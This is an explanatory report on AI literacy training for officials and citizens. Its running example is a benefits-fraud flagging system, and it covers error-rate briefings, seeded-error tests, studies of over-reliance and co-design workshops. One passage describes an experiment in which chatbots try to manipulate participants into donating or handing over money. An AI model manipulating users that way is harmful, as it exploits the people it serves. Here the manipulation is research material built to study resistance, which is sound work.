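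A briefing should do the arithmetic for the committee, so that councillors can object to a welfare system without doing the calculation themselves. It should state that of every 117 people flagged, 97 have done nothing wrong, instead of giving the underlying counts and rates.

Some suppliers will still give committees percentages, so it is worth teaching members to convert them into counts themselves. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% could work out from percentages what a positive mammogram meant. After training in how to turn percentages into counts, 87% could. A residents' panel might improve less, because gynaecologists deal with test results at work, but few lessons about AI have been shown to have such a large effect.

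Members also need to know that the share of correct flags can differ from place to place for the same system. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) illustrates this with software that detects AI-written essays. Suppose it catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of essays written by people. If 1% of 10,000 essays come from AI, the software flags 95 of those and 495 written by people, so about one flag in six is right. If half the essays come from AI, 95% of its flags are right. A supplier who tested a fraud system on a sample in which half the applications were faulty can therefore report a much higher share of correct flags than the city will get if faulty applications are rarer there. The committee should ask how common faulty applications were in the test and are in the city.

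The layout of the numbers matters too. The standard table of right and wrong predictions, called a confusion matrix, confuses many lay readers with both its terms and its design, according to research summarised in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022). The researchers tested four alternative diagrams on 483 people, using predictions of reoffending, and participants liked a flow chart best. Bogucka and colleagues report that, in the same research, everyday terms and a chart showing the direction of reading improved comprehension, which is a better reason to use them than participants' preferences. For the benefits system, the chart would start with 1,000 applications, split them into 30 faulty and 970 sound ones, and then split each group into flagged and not flagged.

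### Cards, courses and simulations

A briefing explains one system to people who must soon make a decision about it. Some teaching materials aim to give people knowledge they can apply to systems that are new to them. Researchers have evaluated three formats in quite different ways, so the results are hard to rank.

*Empowering end-users in co-designing AI*, by Smith, Sadek and Mougenot, presents a card toolkit covering 16 competencies from an existing AI literacy framework. Each card has information on one side and a prompt for ideas on the other. The prompts begin with "What if?", a technique borrowed from designers. In the benefits example, such a prompt might be "What if the system had learned from only one district?" Imperial College London offers the cards free in English, Chinese and Japanese.

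Fifty people without a technical background wrote questions about future AI systems before and after using the cards. Their later questions were more critical, covered more topics and contained more AI-related keywords. The keywords are weak evidence, because people naturally repeat words they have just read. The increase in criticism is more interesting, since a committee needs to ask better questions. But people may also ask better questions on a second attempt because they have had time to think, and comparing the same people before and after cannot separate that from the effect of the cards.

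Smith and colleagues also tried the toolkit in a co-design workshop with six people, three of whom had no background in AI. In interviews afterwards, participants described a shared vision and common ground. That is encouraging for a workshop, which depends on people working together, but a committee that shares a supplier's vision can still approve a bad system.

The course *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) takes longer and relies on discussion. A small group learns together, without a teacher, over five 90-minute sessions. One or two facilitators, who need no expertise in AI, keep the group on track with short videos and prepared exercises. There is no homework, and a comic accompanies each session.

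In the opening session, participants write a recipe for chicken noodle soup and argue about whose is best. They find that the answer depends on whether you ask a chef, a parent or a café owner. Which algorithm is best also depends on whom you ask. Later sessions use credit card fraud to show that people choose which mistakes a system tries to avoid, and a simulation of discriminatory hiring to explore bias. They also use an imaginary child protection agency that scores families for risk. The hiring and child protection cases are close to what a public committee might face.

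New York University ran the course for 15 librarians and other staff in the summer of 2023, and for 26 at its Abu Dhabi campus that autumn. Participants rated their own understanding on a scale up to 10. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in the first group and from 4.19 to 5.89 in the second, though most participants still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. They took no test, so nobody knows whether they could find a fault in a system. The employment and wristband study gives a reason not to rely on self-ratings, because its participants sometimes felt they understood less after learning more.

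The evidence that the course can spread is more convincing. Two librarians who attended in the summer led the autumn course, which matters for a city that cannot hire a specialist for every group. Participants asked for concrete steps that ordinary people could take, and found some of the American examples hard to apply to their own situation. A local trainer could address both problems by replacing the child protection case with a system the city is about to buy.

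Interactive simulations have had the most rigorous test. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups, totalling 605 adults in the United States. One group used web tutorials in which they could change settings and watch how an AI system's results responded, another read the same explanations as static text, and a third had no lesson. The lessons covered diversity, fairness, language models, and the assumptions built into data. Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of CVs, by identifying the problem and choosing a remedy.

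On diversity, the simulation group's average score rose from 69% to 81%, a statistically significant gain. The average score of the group without a lesson rose from 63% to 71%, which narrowly missed significance. The simulation group therefore gained 12 points and the other group 8, but a 4-point difference between groups of about 50 people could easily be chance. The significance tests can't show whether the simulation was better than no lesson, because each compares a group only with its own earlier score. The people without a lesson may have improved because they had just practised on similar questions.

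Zhao and colleagues made the right comparison, using a regression, a statistical model that predicted each person's final score from their first score and the type of lesson. Across all topics, people who read static text scored about 1 point lower than those who used the simulation, and people who had no lesson scored about 4 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.642 and p = 0.127). Even if the simulation were no better than no lesson, about one in eight such experiments would show a gap of at least 4 points.

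The lessons may still have helped. The estimate is imprecise enough that the simulation's true advantage over no lesson could be 9 points or nothing. One difference was significant: on questions about topics they had not been assigned, people without a lesson scored 14 points lower than the simulation group, after adjusting for how well they did on their own topic. The static text group did not differ significantly from the simulation group on these questions either.

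The paper draws a stronger conclusion about this kind of transfer than its method supports. It treats similar scores on assigned and unassigned topics as a sign that knowledge carried over, but someone who learned nothing about either topic would also meet that standard. For example, the simulation group met it on language models, even though performance on that topic declined in some respects in all three groups.

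Well-written text is a reasonable choice for a public body on a small budget. It costs less than a simulation, and a trainer can translate, print and update it when the system changes. It would take a different kind of experiment to find out whether any of these lessons would change what people do when a real system gives them a wrong answer.

### How plain language can mislead

An explanation can be easy to understand and still make people less critical. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), researchers explained an optimisation system through rules, pictures or ordinary sentences, and all three raised people's trust in it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites research on conversational AI in which explanations seemed to raise trust even when they were incorrect. More trust is fine if the system deserves it, but an explanation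 that raises trust in good and bad systems alike does not help a committee choose between them.

Before using a briefing on an AI system, a department can test whether it informs readers. The department gives some readers the real text and others a version that reports three times as many wrongful flags. If both groups approve the system equally often, the text is reassuring readers instead of informing them.

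Some reassuring phrases are easy to spot, such as "We have carried out a risk assessment." *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) found the entries in a government algorithm register too abstract to be meaningful to outsiders, and warned that merely declaring such an assessment may give the public a false sense of security. The briefing should state which risks the assessment found and what the department changed as a result.

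Many of the designers interviewed for *Questioning the AI* hesitated to show accuracy figures to lay users, because the figures are hard to interpret and a system may do worse in real use than in tests. Both worries are fair, and they are reasons to give better figures and name their source rather than to leave them out. Some designers also said that users want to know whether a system is good enough for a particular purpose. One explained that doctors tolerate many false alarms because missing a tumour can change a patient's life. In a benefits office, much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the wrongly flagged applicant, so people may reasonably be less tolerant of them.

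The easiest thing to leave out is the possibility of saying no. A briefing that explains how the system works, how staff will use it and how the department will handle complaints has already assumed that the city will buy it. Schmude and colleagues avoided this by giving each participant a ballot to fill in with "yes" or "no". A briefing can go further and show what the alternatives would achieve. With the invented figures above, and assuming that every investigation of a faulty application finds the fault, the committee's options for each 1,000 applications would include these:

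- Investigate nobody: no faulty applications found, and no honest applicants investigated.
- Investigate 117 applications at random: three or four faulty ones found, and about 113 honest applicants investigated.
- Investigate the 117 that the system flags: 20 faulty ones found, and 97 honest applicants investigated.

Set out like this, the system looks better than it did from the 17% alone, because it finds nearly six times as many faulty applications as a random check. But the most important line, how well caseworkers do now without the system, is still missing, and only the department can supply it. If the department doesn't know, the committee can't tell whether the system would be an improvement, and has a good reason to refuse it or allow only a trial.

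## Testing whether training helps people catch errors

The organisers of most courses described so far asked participants whether they liked the course or felt more confident afterwards, and a few tested their knowledge. None tested whether trainees would accept a wrong output from an AI system, although much of this training is meant to prevent that mistake. The table ranks the main measures of training from weakest to strongest.

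| Measure | What a good result can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People found the course worth their time | An enjoyable course may teach nothing |
| Confidence | People feel able to question a system | Confidence can rise without skill, and a good course on how AI fails may lower it |
| Knowledge test | People can explain a wrongful flag when asked | The question tells them there is something to look for |
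| Seeded errors | People accept right outputs more often than wrong ones when nobody says which are which | They may be more alert than at work, and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Real cases, months later | The skill lasts and survives a normal workload | Other changes in the office may explain the result |

Performance on real cases is the hardest to measure because somebody has to find out which claims were false. When a caseworker dismisses a flag, the office normally closes the file, and nobody learns whether the decision was right. Some months after the course, an evaluator would have to reinvestigate a random sample of both dismissed and upheld flags, which means troubling some honest applicants again.

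None of the experiments below went that far, and the longest reported delay between a lesson and a test is two days. Similarly, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin note in *Rhyme or reason* that there is little information about the longer-term effects of traditional media literacy lessons.

Even a good test of reliance measures only part of the job. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often don't show when AI is useful to doctors. Similarly, besides agreeing or disagreeing with a flag, a caseworker may ring the applicant, ask for a bank statement, or notice that the family needs help.

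### Building a test with seeded errors

Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether a course has made its caseworkers better at checking flags. If every file in the test contains a wrongful flag, a caseworker who rejects everything gets full marks, and a course that merely frightens people looks like a triumph. The test therefore needs files where the system is right as well as files where it is wrong. The office could build it like this:

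1. Collect 80 closed files whose outcome is beyond doubt, 40 with correct flags and 40 with wrongful ones. Two experienced investigators confirm each outcome without knowing what the system said.
2. Use mistakes the system has really made. If there are too few, plant errors of the kind the course deals with, such as a family loan counted as income.
3. Try the files out on a few colleagues, then divide them into two sets of equal difficulty, each with 20 correct and 20 wrongful flags.
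4. Give half the caseworkers set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half the reverse. Have a similar group take both sets without attending the course.
5. Shuffle the files, keep the number of wrongful flags secret, and allow no more time than the job does.
6. For each file, record whether the caseworker upholds the flag, and why.

The reasons matter because a caseworker can set aside a wrongful flag out of dislike for computers and be marked correct without having found the loan.

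*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) matched its test sets in this way for an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Ten people judged 20 reviews in a pilot, and the researchers split the reviews into two sets on which the pilot group had done equally well. In the main experiment, participants judged each review before seeing the AI's advice, so the researchers could see whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

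It also helps to have some people judge the files without seeing the system's output. People make mistakes without AI too, so researchers need this comparison to tell how many of the mistakes came from the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an experiment with tutors and lay people that included such a group. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes than those who saw them.

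The office should report the results for right and wrong outputs separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a single score can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only an overall recommendation, while others also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The extra information raised "appropriate reliance", the share of cases where people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, from 61.8% to 66.9%. But people had only become more willing to follow the AI. They followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The score rose this much because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If half the advice had been wrong, the same behaviour would have raised the score only from 55.8% to 56.4%.

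A test of this size has too few files to certify an individual caseworker, but it can be used to evaluate a course because averages over a few dozen caseworkers are much more precise. For example, a caseworker who upholds 16 of 20 correct flags and 10 of 20 wrongful ones has a gap of 30 percentage points between the two rates, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way.

### Separating skill from suspicion

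The gap between the two acceptance rates is easy to understand, but it tends to shrink when someone accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing, even if their ability to spot errors stays the same. Psychologists often use another measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which accounts for this.

Imagine that every output gives a caseworker some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs look sounder on average than wrong ones, but impressions vary, so the two kinds form overlapping bell curves, which the standard model assumes are equally wide. She accepts any output that looks sounder than some threshold. If she becomes more suspicious, the threshold moves. If she gets better at recognising errors, the curves move apart. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′:

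d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts 84% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. Someone who accepts 90% of both, or 10% of both, has a d′ of 0.

After her course, the imaginary caseworker from the first example accepted 70% of correct flags and 40% of wrongful ones, down from 90% and 60%. The gap between the two rates stayed at 30 percentage points, but her d′ fell from 1.03 to 0.78, so by this measure she became slightly worse at telling correct flags from wrongful ones. If the course had only raised her threshold for accepting flags, she would have accepted about 31% of wrongful flags, rather than 40%, while accepting 70% of correct ones.

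The bell curves are an assumption. Also, z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so researchers have to adjust the scores of people who accept everything. Evaluators should publish both acceptance rates along with d′ so that readers can calculate it themselves.

### A four-minute text for Estonian pupils

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes a small test of this kind with 36 pupils in their last year of school. All of them read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen 19 also read about how it predicts text, its limits and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. These 19 spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes for the other 17.

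The pupils then faced eight maths puzzles written for children four or five years younger. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. Pupils decided whether to use the solution, and if they refused, they picked an answer from four alternatives. One of the wrong solutions gave an object's weight as −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted it.

| | Brief introduction only (17 pupils) | Longer text (19 pupils) |
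|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Gap between right and wrong answers accepted | 25 points | 14.5 points |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant (p = 0.236), but the rise in under-reliance was (p = 0.025). Puppart and Aru do not give the gap or d′, but both can be calculated from the averages they report. On these figures, the pupils who read the longer text were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

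That is only an illustration from a small sample. If each pupil's two kinds of mistake are unrelated, the fall of 10.5 points in the gap has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. The text may have made no difference to how well pupils told right outputs from wrong ones, or even improved it a little. Puppart and Aru also left out five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text. That is understandable, but officials skim briefings too, and the exclusion removed careless readers from only one of the groups.

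The longer text would have seemed effective if it had been judged only by a questionnaire. Pupils who read it felt significantly better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, though not about its limitations.

Slowing down did not obviously help either. Pupils who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru link to slow, analytical thinking, but pupils who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of those.

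Puppart and Aru find the rise in under-reliance hard to explain. They doubt that the text just put pupils off ChatGPT, because that should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the study is too small to rule out a real fall. Whether or not the fall was real, they are right to advise that a lesson on the weaknesses of AI should also describe the tasks it does well.

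### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The length of the lesson might explain the result. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

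Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Reviewers scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. The doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. About 70% of each group looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

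Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. We don't know how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But part of the drop may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled, since a doctor who ignored ChatGPT would probably also have scored lower than a colleague with good advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have shown how large that part was.

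A follow-up trial tested whether cues shown at the moment of decision help doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors who had AI training six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with planted errors in three. The trial's listing on DecenTrialz required at least 10 hours of earlier training. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was based on averaged ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

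This is better evidence than most courses have, and the cues helped doctors who had already been trained. But somebody has to supply the cues with every output, and the doctors may be no better at catching errors than before once the cues are gone. The trial also tested both cues together, so the traffic light alone may have produced the whole effect. Other models can probably detect an error that researchers plant more easily than one that all the models share. If a benefits office built such a light from three fraud models, all trained on the same investigators' past cases, the light could show green for a wrongful flag that reflected the investigators' habits.

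Medical schools have begun to combine teaching with this kind of exercise. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on diagnosis with a chatbot.

### Experiments with better results

Two short texts tested before the Estonian study seem to have worked. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, significantly reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is the result a trainer hopes for. The Estonian text was about as long as theirs.

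A two-hour workshop in a French middle school also gave encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended the workshop. Those 76 learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt. Two days later all the pupils, whether or not they had attended, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils weren't told that half of these prompts left out important information.

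Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. They also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. When they accepted a weak prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, twice as often as the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final work scored 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the other group.

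This seems to reflect skill and not just suspicion, although the evidence for that is weaker. The average d′ for telling good prompts from weak ones was 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.150). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on a problem they had noticed. That would be valuable in a committee, where someone may see a gap in a table and keep quiet.

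Classes were assigned to the workshop by the school's timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores, which is another reason to rank self-reports low as evidence.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught people which topics one language model tended to fail on. Before and after the lesson, 20 participants said whether they would use the model for each of the same 20 questions. Eighteen participants became better at anticipating its failures. An earlier study used much the same lesson and questions but measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help, and found no improvement.

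Both results can be true, because someone may know that the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. Recognising when not to trust an output is still useful for oversight, provided the person can pass the case to someone else. However, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. There was also no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

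Resisting a persuasive machine is a different skill from checking its answers. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had American adults play the part of a language model in training for about 15 minutes. They guessed the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that would earn a reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated purpose, or recommended a featured hotel. (No real money changed hands.)

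The role-play reduced the odds of giving in by 42%. If half the comparison group had given in, about 37% of the role-play group would have done so. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from about 1% to 66%.

People also became less willing to go along with legitimate requests to support the charity or book the suggested hotel. Fan and colleagues see some signs of discernment, such as higher ratings of the hotel chatbot's truthfulness, but acknowledge that the lesson built general resistance. Participants rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but this did not explain their resistance.

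### Why the results differ

The length of the training explains little of the difference in results. Doctors with 20 hours of training still made mistakes, while pupils behaved differently after two hours, and two texts of about the same length led to opposite conclusions. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

To catch an error, a person has to be able to check the answer. The Estonian pupils rejected wrong solutions 69 times but then chose the correct answer only 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among the four alternatives. Many of them apparently could not solve the puzzles, and the text about ChatGPT did not teach them mathematics. Expertise helps to some extent. In *AI Knows Best?*, when the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the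 time and lay people 75.5%. When the AI gave its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. Caseworkers may have an advantage because they know the benefit rules and can look in the file.

Specific warnings seem more promising than general ones. A caseworker who is told that "AI makes mistakes" has no reason to doubt one flag more than another, but if she is told that the system counts family loans as income, she knows where to look. Stringham and colleagues propose two figures for deciding which warnings are worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern described in the warning. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong outputs that fit the pattern divided by the number of right outputs that fit it.

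In the earlier example, 97 of the 117 flags were wrongful and 20 were correct. Suppose 30 of the wrongful flags and one correct flag involve a family loan. A warning about family loans then has a coverage of 31% and an error ratio of 30, so it is worth a caseworker's attention. "Be careful with complicated files" might cover 78 wrongful flags, or 80%. But if 16 correct flags also involve complicated files, the error ratio is 4.9, about the same as for all flags together, and the warning doesn't help her tell wrongful flags from correct ones.

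Specific warnings can also mislead people. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants had apparently applied warnings to questions they did not fit. Warnings go out of date too. Those in the study concerned GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, and a benefits office would need to revise its list of warnings whenever the supplier updated the system.

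Practice with feedback can backfire. In a study by He and colleagues with 234 participants, some people "debugged" an AI that detected fake reviews. They corrected its explanations, judged whether its advice was right, and got immediate feedback. Afterwards they relied on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. Half the advice in the practice round was wrong, which may also have made people overestimate how often the system fails. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling people how common errors are in real use.

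The same lesson can also help one trainee and harm another. In *Knowing About Knowing*, people who overrated their performance tended to rely too little on AI, and a tutorial that corrected their self-assessment helped them. But it could harm people who had underrated themselves. An average could hide both effects, so evaluators should check how results vary with trainees' starting point.

### From single outputs to whole systems

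These experiments are more useful to a benefits office than to a council committee, which votes on a whole system and may never see a single output. Being able to notice that an object can't weigh −200 grams does not obviously help someone notice that a table of error rates leaves out applicants born abroad.

The systems also differ. Most of the recent experiments used chatbots, which produce text that a reader can check for contradictions. A fraud flag may come with no reasoning, in which case the caseworker can only check it against the file.

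The role-play experiment is closest to a committee's situation in one respect, because a supplier giving a presentation is also trying to persuade. But a committee that became harder to persuade in general would reject good systems along with bad ones, and nobody could tell from its refusals alone whether it had become better at telling them apart.

Seeded errors can still work for committees if the planted fault is in the proposal. An evaluator could prepare four short proposals for public systems, each with a supplier's summary. Two would be sound. The third would have an error table that omits a group, and the fourth would describe a system that predicts the cost of care instead of the need for it. Before any discussion, members would privately write down how they would vote and what they would ask. The evaluator would count how many planted faults they found, and how often they turned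 down a sound proposal for a reason that did not apply to it. The committee would then discuss the proposals and vote again, which would show whether a member who had spotted a fault convinced the others.

Four proposals and nine members are too few to estimate d′ reliably. Twenty councils could use the same proposals and pool their results, with half the councils taking the test before their course and half after it. The proposals would cost each council little, and the evaluator could hold back two of them for a second test six months later.

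## Running co-design workshops and citizens' panels

The committee in the benefits example receives a finished proposal. Co-design starts earlier, while the department can still change what a system does and how staff will check it. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually well-documented series of six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. The workshops covered transparency in a broad sense, including where a system's data came from, how certain its answers were, and whether a patient could ask a human to review its decision.

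| Workshop | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open questions | Wrote answers to seven questions on sticky notes, then discussed them | 275 statements, which the researchers grouped into ten themes |
| 2. Card sorting | Sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory | 18 requirements kept |
| 3. Ratings | Rated the risk of five uses of AI and the least transparency they would accept | A minimum for each requirement in each use |
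| 4. Briefing | Heard a technical talk of up to 20 minutes, then rated again | Nearly the same minimums |
| 5. Legal round table | Had lawyers answer the questions they had raised | Legal limits, which the organisers built into the final proposals |
| 6. Votes | Judged 151 concrete proposals in small groups | 79 accepted as they stood |

The five uses were running a chatbot for the public, summarising documents for clinicians, prioritising patients, proposing diagnoses and recommending treatment.

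### Settling what is still open to change

Before inviting anyone, a department should write down what participants can change, what they can't, and who will reply to their proposals. For the benefits system, the open questions might be which facts about a household the system may use, how long a caseworker has to check a flag, and whether to use it at all. Participants can't change the law on who is entitled to a benefit, and telling them this at the start keeps them from spending the workshop on it.

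Organisers can easily forget to let participants reject a use of AI altogether. *When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes workshops on hiring software that included a "Question Zero", which asked whether AI was necessary at all. In Geneva, participants rated the minimum transparency they would need to accept each use, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scale had no value for refusing, so a 10 could have come from someone who wanted full information or from someone who didn't want AI recommending treatment on any terms. A box marked "I would not accept this" would have distinguished these answers.

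Organisers should be prepared to give up their own plans. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) set out to build a general-purpose tool that teachers in Hawaii could use to check AI output for cultural errors, but dropped the idea after the teachers explained how much cultural knowledge depends on local relationships and trust. A department has invited people too late if it signed the contract before the first session or if it defers every proposal to a later version.

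### Recruiting and paying participants

The Geneva organisers chose 31 of 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, 4 software developers, 6 administrative and communication staff, a researcher, 3 medical students, 4 patients, a carer and a parent. The organisers wanted variety and did not try to mirror the population. Between 20 and 29 people came to each session, and four new members joined at the fourth to replace those who had left.

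Lunch-break sessions suit busy hospital staff, but probably not patients who have to travel. Only six of the panel's 31 members represented patients and families. The members were also volunteers, and all 29 who answered the first questionnaire had already used AI privately. A benefits office that recruited in the same way would hear little from claimants who avoid computers, so it should recruit some of them through welfare advisers.

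Recruitment went badly for one of Munarini's workshops for young people. Ten people registered, but only one was in the room when it was due to start. Three more arrived over the next forty minutes, two of whom had not registered. Munarini did not pay participants and, to protect their privacy, had not asked for contact details, so she could not send reminders. Her other workshops, which were part of larger events, drew more people. The workshops differed in too many ways to show how much payment would have helped, but she could have protected privacy without ruling out reminders. The organisers in Geneva did this by giving each participant a code and keeping the list linking codes to names separately from the answers.

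The teachers in Hawaii received a $40 gift card for an hour. For claimants, the department should also cover travel and childcare, and make sure the payment doesn't count as income and reduce their benefit. It should then track who stops coming, because if claimants leave and staff stay, the mix of people on the panel changes even if every place is filled.

### Teaching before or after asking for views

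An opening talk gives people words for their concerns, but it can also suggest concerns they didn't have. Munarini began with ten minutes on AI hype, biased algorithms, the belief that technology can fix social problems, and companies that use ethics as a cover. She also described a chatbot that a South African civil society organisation had designed with participatory methods, but participants still heard a good deal of criticism before anyone asked for their opinion. If their answers repeat the vocabulary and examples on the slides, those answers may reflect the organisers' views rather than their own.

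The Geneva organisers therefore asked participants for their views before teaching them. Of the 29 people who answered the first questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, yet the group still had plenty to say. The organisers had drawn the 26 cards for the second workshop from a Swiss government standard, the EU's AI Act and an index developed at Stanford University. The resulting set of requirements left out the confidentiality of patients' data and patients' consent. Participants kept raising both, and the organisers added them at the last workshop.

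Teaching first can still make sense when people can't picture what the system does. In Hawaii, some teachers had no experience with AI in the classroom. The facilitators asked what participants already used, gave a short talk on possible uses, and only then asked about concerns. The talk was the same in all four workshops, so differences between the groups did not come from different introductions. But the facilitators also showed everyone a chatbot playing Captain Cook and a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a crop that recalls the islands' colonisation. These examples could have prompted the worry about cultural misrepresentation, although half of the teachers said they had already seen bias in AI output.

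Asking participants both before and after teaching them combines the advantages of both approaches and lets organisers see whether the lesson changed anything. The Geneva briefing, which covered methods for explaining an AI system's output and the limits of each, barely changed the results. The average minimum for each of the five uses moved by at most 0.25 points on the 10-point scale, while individual answers to the same question typically varied by 2 to 4 points.

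Participants' views may have stayed stable because they were already well founded, though stability alone doesn't show this, since prejudices are stable too. 84% had said it was essential that a person can ask for human review of an automated decision, and a lecture on explanation methods gives no reason to drop that requirement. They also distinguished sensibly between uses. After the briefing, their average minimums ranged from 6.5 for the public chatbot to 7.7 for treatment.

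The lesson may also have been too short. It covered five technical topics in 20 minutes, about four minutes each, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues report no test of whether anyone understood them. Participants then had 25 minutes to rate 18 requirements for each of five uses, which is at least 90 ratings at less than 17 seconds each. At that pace, people may repeat what they wrote last time.

The panel was too small to detect a modest change. Averages rose slightly for 16 of the 18 requirements, with the largest rise (0.64 points) for concrete examples of what a system can and can't do. These rises could reflect a small real effect or chance. Some minimums were already above 8, which left little room to rise, and an average can also stay the same while some people's scores go up and others' go down. Bjelogrlic and colleagues write that participants' appetite for transparency grew, but their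 own analysis found the shift too small to count as a change.

The result is reasonable evidence that a short technical talk will not reassure people, because a drop of two points would probably have been visible even in this panel. It is weak evidence about a longer course, or one on a different subject. To find out, organisers could give the briefing to a random half of the panel first and test what people had understood. Several hospitals would have to pool their results, because if members' average ratings varied by about 2 points, the two halves of a 28-person panel would have to differ by roughly 1.5 points to stand out from chance. The Geneva team has published its materials so that others can repeat the workshops.

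### Mixing or separating lay people and experts

Every small group in Geneva contained several kinds of participant. The organisers argued that transparency must satisfy non-experts and also be feasible and lawful, so all the participants should discuss it together. A developer can then explain straight away that a request is impossible, and a patient can explain why a cheaper alternative would not meet their needs.

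The organisers reduced the risk of patients deferring to doctors by having everyone in the first workshop write down ideas before any discussion. In the second, they asked people to judge how relevant a requirement was without considering whether it was feasible, which stopped technical staff from ruling things out early. The lawyers came to the fifth workshop to answer questions participants had already raised, but did not join the groups, so they could inform the panel without setting its agenda.

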